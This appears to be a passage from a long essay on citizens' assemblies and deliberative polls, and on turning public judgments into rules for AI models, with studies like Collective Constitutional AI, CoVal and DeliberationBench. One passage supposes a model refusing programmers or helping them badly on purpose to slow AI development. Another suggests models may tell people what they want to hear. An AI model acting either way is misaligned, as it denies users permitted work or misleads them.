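Spain's assembly approved a similar cut two years later with 93% support. The Spanish members had a looser remit, to imagine a safer and fairer Spain in a changing climate, and they voted after the worst of the pandemic. They also presented shorter hours as a way to reduce commuting. Any of these differences could explain the opposite result, so neither vote alone is good evidence of citizens' considered view on working less.

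### Willingness to pay

The 2021 America in One Room poll on climate and energy is more informative about change because it had a control group. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On 22 of the 27 most divisive questions, the change also differed significantly from the control group's.

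One statement called for serious action on greenhouse gases because waiting would be an irresponsible risk with "our kids' future". Agreement rose by 15 points to 78%, and Republicans moved the most, from 36% to 57%. Support for reaching net zero by 2050, meaning that the country would no longer add to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, rose from 54% to 66%.

Participants were less keen on measures restricting what they could buy. The party figures below were collected after the deliberation and come from Ono (2021), *Deliberative Approach to Energy and Climate Challenges Shows How to Bring Americans*. The overall figures in the last two rows are estimates based on each party's share of the sample.

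| Statement or proposal | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to act is an irresponsible risk with our children's future | 78% | 95% | 78% | 57% |
| Reach net zero by 2050 | 66% | 85% | 70% | 39% |
| Allow only electricity in new buildings and major appliances by 2035 | about 56% | 76% | 53% | 32% |
| End sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035 | about 49% | 71% | 44% | 23% |

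Participants from all parties also wanted the transition to be affordable for people on low and middle incomes and to do as little harm as possible to jobs and American competitiveness. They supported climate action more than before, but they had not agreed to slower growth in return.

The organisers asked how much people would pay to reach net zero, and the answers barely changed. In written replies to a webinar audience, Stanford explained that participants had discussed some of the costs but had not deliberated about their own willingness to pay. That may be right, but people may also simply dislike paying, and more discussion might not have changed their answers.

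An experiment by MacKenzie and Caluwaerts (2021), in *Paying for the future*, supports the organisers' explanation. In it, 330 people considered two climate policies, an increase in the US federal petrol tax and a tree-planting programme. Those who discussed the policies with each other became more supportive of government action on the tax, and more willing to pay a higher one, than those who did not. Their discussion was about the cost, which was one issue among many in the national poll.

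Nobody in the experiment had to pay the tax, though, so promising to pay it was easy. Evidence about what people actually do is limited, but CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) reports that many members of national climate assemblies change their own behaviour afterwards. Even so, people who volunteer for a climate assembly may be unusually ready to change, and flying less by choice is easier to accept than a law that applies to everyone.

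Willingness to pay can also change a good deal without any deliberation. In an ordinary poll published in October, AP-NORC (2021) found that about half of Americans would pay something towards a carbon fee. About a third would support the fee even if their energy cost $100 more, twice the share in a similar 2018 survey.

### Speaking for future generations

People not yet born can't take part in a deliberation, so Japanese researchers asked living people to speak for them, an approach known as future design. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this approach with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology, using real money.

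The students played in groups of three, each standing for one generation in a chain of five. A sixth group in each chain only received what the others left it. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen and divide it among themselves. If they took the larger sum, the next group's two options each fell by 900 yen. If they took the smaller sum, the next group had the same choice. If every group took the larger sum, the first got 3,600 yen, the second 2,700, and so on until the fifth got nothing. If every group took the smaller sum, each group got 2,700 yen. Taking the smaller sum, the sustainable choice, therefore cost each member about 300 yen (less than $3) and brought them nothing in return.

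Each group had up to ten minutes to talk. In some chains, the researchers asked one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups. That member's pay still depended on what the group took.

| | Groups | Chose the sustainable option |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| One member spoke for later groups | 35 | 21 (60%) |

The spokespeople seem to have influenced the other members of their groups, 54% of whom ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the students in ordinary groups. The effect was concentrated in groups where at least one member was not "prosocial" (inclined to share fairly in a separate test). None of the nine ordinary groups of this kind chose the sustainable option, but 13 of the 21 with a spokesperson did. When all three members were prosocial, having a spokesperson made no clear difference.

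The statistical evidence is weaker than it would be from 60 independent groups, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. It is safer to compare the 12 chains. Ordinary chains averaged 1.4 sustainable choices out of five, and chains with spokespeople averaged 3.0. If spokespeople made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt obliged to do what they thought their professors wanted. And in a group of three, the spokesperson is a third of the membership, a much larger share than most assemblies could give to people speaking for the future.

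Every group in the experiment deliberated, and nearly three-quarters of those without a spokesperson took the money, so the experiment isn't evidence that deliberation by itself makes people more generous to future generations. Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Imaginary future generations*, cite a later experiment by Koirala and others in which deliberation with majority voting was again not enough. Timilsina and colleagues also reanalysed recordings of the Kochi discussions and found that groups chose sustainably more often when somebody volunteered to open the discussion from a neutral position. These groups considered a wider range of ideas.

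Imagining the future may change people's choices even without discussion. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) found that people playing a one-person version of the game made more sustainable choices after putting themselves in the position of future generations.

In Bangladesh, however, adding a spokesperson for the future to the group game had no effect on city dwellers, a high proportion of whom put their own interests first. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, tried a stronger version designed for competitive societies. All three group members first act as the next generation and say what they would want from the present one, then return to the present and decide.

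A recent American experiment is more discouraging, though it involved no deliberation. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-generated letter from the future, written in the voice of an unnamed person or of the parent's own child as an adult. Both kinds of letter made parents more concerned about future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity. The spokespeople in Kochi had an advantage over a letter because they could answer objections and had a say in the decision.

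### Why climate assemblies rarely debate growth

Organisers of climate assemblies decide the goal in advance, which is an obvious objection to using any of these results. Most of the assemblies that Lage and colleagues studied had a target, such as net zero or a 40% cut in emissions, and none had a remit to discuss growth. Finland's members discussed a set of measures that a ministry had already drawn up. A member who thought the target would reduce growth too much could vote against individual measures, but had no obvious way to object to the goal itself. A member who thought the economy should stop growing altogether had the same problem. In France, the target even gave members a reason to reject the shorter working week without discussing whether people should produce less.

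A webinar audience member raised a version of this objection with the organisers of the 2021 American poll, asking why they had not held a deliberation on climate and the economy when most people worry that acting on one will wreck the other. Stanford replied that the 72 proposals had included a number of economic issues.

Participants considered jobs, competitiveness and household budgets, and they could reject the target, as most Republicans did with the 2050 deadline. The expert panel included people from the oil and gas industry. But the questions mostly treated the economy as something to protect on the way to net zero. Participants were not asked how much growth they would give up to reach net zero sooner, or whether they wanted more growth.

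Organisers have good reason to set a target, because it forces members to compare specific measures. A general debate about growth could easily end in a statement that everyone can accept because it commits nobody to anything. The public's lack of knowledge is no reason to avoid the subject. In Stanford CDDRL's *Together For Our Planet*, James Fishkin says that climate and energy suit a deliberative poll because they are important, complex and poorly understood, and because they divide the parties. Economic growth arguably meets all four conditions.

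Malcolm Fairbrother and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a lower standard of living so that people in the future could live better. CSSN's *Would you be willing to reduce your standard of living* reports that the answer depended significantly on how much people trusted politics. People who expected living standards to rise were also more willing to make the sacrifice, which is surprising, since richer descendants would need it less. Organisers could put this question to participants and a control group before and after a deliberation. They would also need to ask both groups what they expect to happen to living standards, because an optimistic briefing might make people more willing to sacrifice before anyone had discussed whether they should.

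## Turning public judgments into rules for AI models

Most of the recommendations described so far were for governments. Companies that build AI models can also write the public's views into the rules their models follow. This works well for judgments about how a model should behave, but badly for judgments about how fast a company should build the next one.

### What a value specification is

A value specification is the written principles and training choices that define how an AI model should behave. OpenAI calls its written principles the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

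OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules from defaults. Users can't override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, but they can override a default, such as the model's usual tone. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people to read and debate. Its models don't yet follow it fully, partly because it usually describes how OpenAI wants them to behave up to three months in the future.

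Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for Claude and uses it at several stages of training. Claude generates conversations where the constitution is relevant, writes responses that fit it, and ranks possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on these conversations, responses and rankings.

Constitutional AI, an earlier and simpler method, shows more clearly how a sentence can change a model's behaviour. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training on many of these choices makes the preferred kind of response more likely, but the model can still break the principle.

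### From statements to principles

Three projects have tried to get principles for AI models from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a joint project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, Huang, Liao and colleagues trained a model on principles that Americans had proposed and voted on. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the company's Model Spec. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman built a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation.

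| Project | Participants | What they did | How the organisers combined the answers | Did participants talk to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 Americans | Wrote short statements and voted on them | Kept statements with support across opinion groups | No |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four responses to each prompt and gave reasons | Looked for disagreements with the Spec and proposed changes | No |
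| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | Described their values and judged which were wiser | Ranked values by direct and indirect votes | No, only to a chatbot |

None of these was a mini-public, because nobody had to answer another participant's objection. Huang and colleagues used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. Participants could add statements but couldn't reply to anyone else's. They cast an average of 34 votes each.

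The organisers of all three projects strongly influenced the result. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, and supplied 21 statements to start the voting. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. They rejected, for example, a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

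They then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus". Software divided the voters into two groups with different voting patterns, one almost twice the size of the other. The score is the share of the first group likely to agree multiplied by the share of the second. For example, a statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group scores only 0.70, even though its overall support is higher, at about 89% compared with 86%. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have become a principle.

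*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. The formula gives a large, cohesive minority something close to a veto, but it doesn't protect a small or scattered one, since a principle that one in ten people in each group rejects still scores 0.81. Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, which made the two easier to compare. Their choice had little to do with how much agreement is enough.

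OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of writing rules. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses, and a reasoning model ranked the same four according to the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's judgments, because the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. It may have favored responses people tend to like even where the Spec's wording doesn't require it.

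To turn disagreements into new rules, OpenAI tried both an automated system and a researcher who read the responses. The researcher, but not the automated system, noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

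Klingefjord and colleagues argue that statements on Polis are too vague to guide a model. One principle from the earlier project was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". The researchers had a chatbot interview people about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, until it could describe what each person would pay attention to in answering. Participants then read short stories about someone moving from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

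If one person judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, the first vote also counts indirectly towards D. PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, adds up these direct and indirect votes. The votes produced a graph of 85 values with 100 links. When participants saw their own value's position, 89% said it was fair.

But GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been approving a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model. A simple check would be to show half the participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction.

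### What training on public principles changed

Only Huang and colleagues went on to train models. They trained two that were identical except that one used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two sets of principles, or constitutions, overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

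The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists know the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

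The public model's answers to opinion polls matched those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the principles on impartiality. Human raters also scored the two models slightly differently on harm, but the paper calls the scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

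These tests show that changing the constitution changed the model, but they don't show that the model follows each principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that the question was still open. A sponsor who promises participants that a model will follow their rules should therefore plan a separate test for each rule.

### What a single sentence leaves out

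A principle has to specify what a model should do, so it can't easily record that 40% of people wanted the opposite. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset OpenAI's researchers published in January 2026, shows some of this loss. It used the same pool of about 1,000 people, who had also written and rated criteria for a good response to each prompt. The full version keeps an average of 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict, while the core version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible.

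One prompt was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The full list includes criteria that the model should give arguments on both sides, that it should stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming, and that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. The core list tells the model to set out the pros and cons and let the user decide. Anyone who wanted a straight answer has disappeared. (It is hard to tell how many people that was, because only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it.)

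In a follow-up study, the core criteria matched the crowd's average ranking of responses about as often as the full criteria did, on 76% of comparisons versus 75%. However, an average ranking hides most of the disagreement between people. When Hitzig and colleagues compared the criteria with individual people's choices, both versions matched only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

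A merged sentence can also lose its practical content. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of combining opinions into one statement. A statement chosen by ranking was the most representative, but two AI judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on it. A summary written to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated this summary far less representative than the ranked statement, while the other rated it only slightly less representative. Specific wording may therefore lose less support than organisers fear, and they can find out by asking the participants.

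Leaving divisive statements out of the constitution also creates a problem. The model will still have to respond when a user raises the subject, so the company's other training choices will determine its response. A better record would show how many people opposed each principle and why, and list the questions on which participants couldn't agree.

### What the companies did with public input in 2026

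OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec since 2024, and that staff from across the company approve the final version. It released the CoVal dataset so that others could study disagreements, and warned that the dataset's criteria represent the participants' views rather than its own.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January, after seeking feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Its announcement doesn't mention any public vote or deliberation. The new document replaces a list of separate principles with long explanations of why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. One-line statements from a Polis vote fit this format poorly, while a consensus conference's report would fit better because it contains reasons.

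A panel that wanted to comment on the constitution would face practical obstacles. Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic should have produced a version better suited to the public. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes, so a panel wouldn't know whom to persuade.

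Anthropic has gathered opinions in other ways, including interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users. Its *Societal Impacts* page says it uses such research to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic (2026) also published a late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans and linked the results to its proposals for new laws.

Respondents to that survey chose up to three things that should happen to make AI serve humanity's interests. The most common choices were legal liability for AI companies (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). Only 27% chose slowing AI development for safety, although around six in ten Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. These answers are compatible, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still expect liability to do more good. But they suggest that people who say "too fast" are often complaining rather than requesting a slowdown, which matters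 to anyone trying to turn that judgment into a rule.

### Two judgments, one of which becomes a rule

Some judgments are easy to turn into rules. Participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents wanted agents to get approval before completing risky actions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* similarly reports that about eight in ten people in an international survey of more than a thousand preferred an AI system that asks before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that makes it slower.

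Start with the judgment "Ask for approval before finalising an action". The model can do this itself, so nobody else has to act first. The wording still leaves open which actions count and what happens to the two in ten who may not want to be asked. A fuller version might read:

> Before an action that spends money, commits the user to something or is hard to undo, describe the action and wait for the user's approval. Do not ask about trivial steps. The user may approve a type of action in advance, up to a limit, and may withdraw that approval at any time.

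The first sentence reflects the survey's focus on high stakes and fits OpenAI's existing guidance that models should minimise irreversible actions. The last sentence makes the rule a default, so people who dislike interruptions can switch most of them off.

The company would write tasks, such as booking a flight, and generate two endings for each. In the flight task, the model would buy the ticket in one ending and show the price and wait in the other. An AI model or a human rater would pick the ending that fits the rule, and training would make that behaviour more common.

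The test should include both risky and trivial tasks. Suppose the company tries two models on 100 of each. The first asks for approval on 98 of the risky tasks and 90 of the trivial ones. The second asks on 95 of the risky tasks and 5 of the trivial ones. The first misses fewer risky tasks, but people who have to approve 90 trivial steps will soon approve everything without reading it. The company should then show some of the results to the original participants and ask whether the models' behavior matches what they meant. For payments, it should also build the approval step into the software, so that the model can't access the user's card details until the user presses a button.

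The view that AI is moving too fast for politics, which is close to one in the Swiss assembly's preamble, is much harder to turn into a rule for a model. Companies decide when to train and release models, and legislatures decide how quickly to pass laws. A model answering a user's question can do neither. A principle such as "Choose the response that most slows AI development" might make the model refuse to help programmers, or help them badly on purpose. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, and most users would be alarmed if a model sabotaged their work because a citizens' panel was worried about progress.

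Most of this judgment therefore belongs in a company's release policy or in legislation. What remains for the model is how to discuss the subject:

> When a user asks whether AI is moving too fast, say whether you mean research, release or use. Give the main arguments for going faster and for going slower. Report what polls and deliberations have found, including how many people disagreed. Mention that the company that trained you has an interest in the answer. Do not push the user towards a conclusion.

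This could make public debate better informed, but it won't delay any model. A company that adopted it and then said it had acted on the public's concern about pace would be misleading people.

### Deliberation as a test of a model's influence

The instruction not to push users is hard to check, because a model can influence people without appearing to. It is also too simple, since accurate information from a model may change someone's mind for good reasons. DeliberationBench, published in March 2026, compares conversations with AI models to deliberative polls in an attempt to separate good influence from bad.

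Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 proposals. Three-quarters discussed their topic with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest chatted with a model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversation.

Conversations averaged ten minutes. People's answers moved by about 0.9 points in either direction on American political issues and 1.3 on questions about chatbots. Opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the earlier deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but it was not detectable among people who talked about travel.

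The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). The spread of opinion grew slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than fellow citizens to give people answers they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

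The comparison is useful only if changes of opinion in deliberative polls are a sound standard. Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that they have to assume people in these polls change their minds mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion. They also have to assume that a different random sample would have changed its views in much the same way.

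The evidence for both assumptions is mixed. Deliberative polls largely avoid group polarization, which supports the first, but a slanted briefing could still sway every group at once. As for the second, about half of the proposals come from Meta's 2023 forum, where few of the American participants' changes differed clearly from the control group's. Many of the shifts used as the standard could therefore be mostly noise. Noise would normally weaken an association, so it doesn't account for the overall result, but it makes the standard unreliable for any single proposal.

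The chatbot half also has a conflict of interest, because Meta sponsored the forum that sets the standard and one of the six models tested was Meta's Llama 4 Scout. And even if a model moves people's views in the same direction as the forum did, that doesn't show it gave good reasons, since a bad argument could have the same effect. Models also learn from the same public debates that the people who write the briefings draw on, so both could overlook the same considerations.

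For these reasons, Dale and colleagues treat a missing or negative association as a warning to investigate, and don't want companies to train models to match deliberative polls. This is a sensible way to use the polls. If users who talk to a company's model become keener on fast AI development, while participants in a balanced deliberation become more cautious, the company should have to explain the difference. Nobody can run this check yet, because none of the 65 proposals concerns pace. The standard would also need frequent updating, since a poll about the speed of AI could be out of date within a year.

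### Could AI delegates deliberate for people?

If conversations with a model resemble deliberation in some respects, organisers might be tempted to run deliberations without people. Low and colleagues built a public website, Habermolt, to try a version of this. An AI agent interviews each user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins debates on the user's behalf, where it writes an opinion, proposes statements and ranks other agents' statements. The site compares the rankings to choose a winning statement, and users can correct anything their agent has written.

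A delegate wouldn't need childcare or a free weekend, and thousands could take part for the price of a small assembly. By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates.

But the agents made people sound alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on a fresh interview about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and people who complete an interview may hold more unusual views. Still, the most likely explanation is that the underlying models filled in missing information about their users with their own usual answer.

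Users rarely caught such mistakes. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight revised one, despite weekly emails inviting them to check. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions or may not have checked them.

A more basic difficulty is that users are absent when the arguments are made. An agent can change its ranking after reading a good objection, but its user hasn't heard the objection and may still hold the same view. A user who later reads the winning statement might change their mind, but Low and colleagues say the site can't yet distinguish this from the user correcting the agent's mistake.

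AI delegates could help organisers collect arguments before a mini-public meets, as long as each user checks what their delegate wrote. But they can't show what people would think about the pace of AI after deliberating. If a thousand delegates agreed on a slowdown, or on full speed, their agreement might only reflect the defaults of the few models they run on.

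## When the results have a legitimate claim to be used

A panel on the pace of AI might have 40 or 400 members, but its conclusions could affect millions of people who were never invited, and many of them will disagree. A decision based on those conclusions is legitimate if the people who disagree have good reason to accept it anyway. It isn't obvious that a fair discussion among a few hundred strangers gives them that reason.

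### The case for following a mini-public

James Fishkin argues that the results of a deliberative poll have a claim to be used because they show what the public would think under good conditions. Without such a poll, he says, politicians can only ignore the public or consult ordinary polls, which mostly record impressions of headlines. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan that he cites, support for moving to private pension funds fell from 69% to 29% once participants had considered that they would bear the investment risk themselves. Fishkin compares deliberation to a trial, where nobody would prefer the verdict jurors would have given before hearing the evidence.

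Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in her 2020 book *Open Democracy* that people chosen by lot can represent everyone else as legitimately as politicians can. Everybody has the same chance of being drawn in a lottery, whereas elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. She thinks an assembly of ordinary citizens could hold real power instead of only advising the people who do.

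### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less legitimate, because everyone else would have to defer to them blindly.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont says people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect someone else's decisions to match those they would make themselves if they thought the matter through with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about nuclear engineering does not if they pick a candidate with similar values to decide about it. So Lafont does not object to delegation, or to relying on others for technical knowledge.

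Suppose that 64 of a panel's 100 members arrive wanting slower AI development, 20 of them change their minds, and nobody moves the other way. The panel ends with 44 members who want a slowdown and 56 who don't. Grace, who wasn't on the panel, also wants a slowdown. The government tells her that the public would reject one after proper deliberation. But 44 of the 64 members who started out agreeing with her (69%) still did at the end, so the best guess is that she would have kept her view.

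In the Japanese poll, by contrast, at least 40 of every 69 initial supporters must have changed their minds, so a supporter who didn't take part had some reason to think they would have changed theirs too. Organisers can help outsiders judge this by publishing the final views of members who began with each opinion. That makes deference only a little better informed, because people can share an opinion for different reasons. For example, a truck driver and a safety researcher may both want AI to slow down, but a promise of better testing might satisfy only the researcher.

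Lafont also argues that political decisions differ from scientific ones because they force people to do things. Scientists can ignore a view they consider long disproved, but a majority that imposes a law owes its opponents reasons that address their actual concerns, however misguided those concerns seem. A panel can conclude that a slowdown is unnecessary without giving Grace such reasons.

### Replies to Lafont

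One reply is that deference isn't blind if people agree to it and can withdraw their agreement. Lafont answers that citizens who hand all decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy merely because they can change their minds later. This seems right, because consent gives people a reason to put up with a decision but no reason to expect it to reflect their values.

Fishkin replies that outsiders can see why participants changed their minds, as in Japan, and judge those reasons. This reply is stronger when participants changed their minds mainly for one reason. On the pace of AI, they may do so for many reasons, some involving forecasts that nobody can check. Fishkin's reply also requires somebody to tell the public what the reasons were.

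A third approach meets much of Lafont's objection by giving up the idea that the panel should have the last word. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on a blog about sortition, suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public can scrutinise a proposal before it becomes law. Voters then have representatives whose positions they know.

Democratic theorists have also looked for ways to involve more people. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the debate, describes two proposals. The political scientist Mark Warren suggests holding many mini-publics, so that people can follow the ones on subjects they care about and choose to trust the rest. Fishkin proposes Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which everyone could deliberate in small groups. If nearly everybody took part, hardly anyone would have to defer to other people's conclusions,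 but no country has tried it, and the cost would be enormous.

Most of this dispute disappears if the panel only advises. Grace doesn't have to defer to advice, and her elected representatives can reject it. Lafont herself supports using a panel's findings this way, to help the public question and put pressure on politicians. Fishkin's point about visible reasons then matters most, because advice without reasons gives the public nothing to argue with. Deliberation Day is also much less necessary if the panel is advisory.

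But the label "advisory" can be misleading. If a government announces that the people have spoken and then does what the panel recommended, opponents are still expected to defer. A company can also apply a panel's advice to a product with a billion users without any vote in a legislature. Users who dislike how a chatbot behaves can often switch to another, but nobody can opt out of the pace at which AI develops.

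### Whether outsiders trust the result

Some people want a say in decisions about AI. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 60% of UK adults don't feel they have meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. But people who want a say themselves may not be satisfied if it goes to 100 strangers instead.

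Surveys on mini-publics in general suggest that trust depends heavily on what governments do with the recommendations. *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2023) reports an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. When the government fully adopted a mini-public's recommendations, political support among the wider public tended to be higher than after an ordinary decision by politicians. When the government didn't adopt them, support was lower than if it had never convened a mini-public. A sponsor who expects to reject most of a panel's recommendations may therefore do better not to convene one.

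People are also most likely to question a process when they lose. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as fair "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (April 2026) ran an experiment to test whether hearing from other people could increase losers' consent. They asked 181 American crowdworkers to vote on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, then told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

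About half the participants first explored a display of other people's positions, where they could read about those people's lives and hear recordings of them explaining their experiences. Separately, an AI system had earlier interviewed about half of all participants for 45 minutes about their own lives and opinions. The table shows the display's effect, in standard deviations, among people who had not been interviewed. An effect of 0.71 would move an average person above roughly three-quarters of those who never saw the display.

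| Outcome | Effect of the display | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | +0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | +0.29 | 0.06 |
| Support for the policies | +0.10 | 0.32 |

People trusted the process more without changing their minds about the policies, which is what losers' consent requires. The effect on willingness to comply was smaller and just missed statistical significance. A sponsor could copy the idea by publishing recordings of panel members on both sides explaining their reasons.

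The display raised trust much less among people who had given an interview, by about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and took the loss harder. One interviewee said that when a vote went their way "they must have listened", but that they wouldn't feel heard if it failed. Giving people a say may therefore raise their expectations as well as their trust.

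The participants were paid volunteers reacting to a simulated decision that had no consequences for them, and none of them was judging a mini-public. To make the display match the bad news, the researchers also showed each person profiles of a crowd that disagreed with them about the proposal. That was a reasonable way to run the experiment, but it means that people came to trust a process whose result was fixed in advance. Trust among outsiders is worth having, but a dishonest sponsor could earn it too, so it can't be the only test of legitimacy.

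### National samples and worldwide products

Companies sell the same models in many countries, while most mini-publics draw their members from one. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that Anthropic got its publicly sourced principles only from Americans, but interviewed Claude users in 159 countries in a single week about how they use it. So the company can reach people around the world. But those interviews weren't a deliberation, and Claude users are not a sample of the people faster AI would affect, since a translator who has lost work to AI, for example, may never have opened a chatbot.

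Landemore proposes consulting people through the AI platforms themselves, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people. She accepts that the resulting document would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because women who won the vote could then change the law, whereas a Nigerian user has no vote in the United States or at OpenAI.

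She also recommends reporting results by region, so that a worldwide average doesn't hide disagreement. At the end of Meta's 2023 forum, 82% of Brazilian participants but only 54% of Americans saw a positive impact from AI. Those figures are only a proxy for views on pace, but if those views differ as much, a single average would misrepresent both countries.

### When the sponsor makes the product

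A company that pays for a panel on its own product can narrow the question, and it also decides how much the answer affects. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the principles Anthropic collected from the public influenced only part of the model's training, so the project took the rest of the model's development as given. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* complains that public input of this kind is non-binding unless and until OpenAI decides otherwise.

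OpenAI's record gives some support to this complaint. In 2023 it funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. The company has since collected public views on its Model Spec but has not given the public a decision to make.

A company that sponsors a deliberation on the pace of technological change may have an interest in either speed or delay. Delaying a product loses it revenue, so it may hope that the panel will favour speed, but a company with a comfortable lead might welcome a slowdown that also binds its rivals. Observers therefore can't correct for a sponsor's bias by assuming that it wants to go faster, which is a good reason to have somebody else run the exercise.

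### Adopting the advice one likes

Sponsors rarely reject a whole set of recommendations and are more likely to pick from it. *Cherry-Picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Proposals were more likely to succeed if they were cheap, had support within the municipality and didn't challenge existing policy. Some of this is sensible, since an expensive idea needs a stronger case. But it also means public input tends to have the least effect where the authorities disagree with it.

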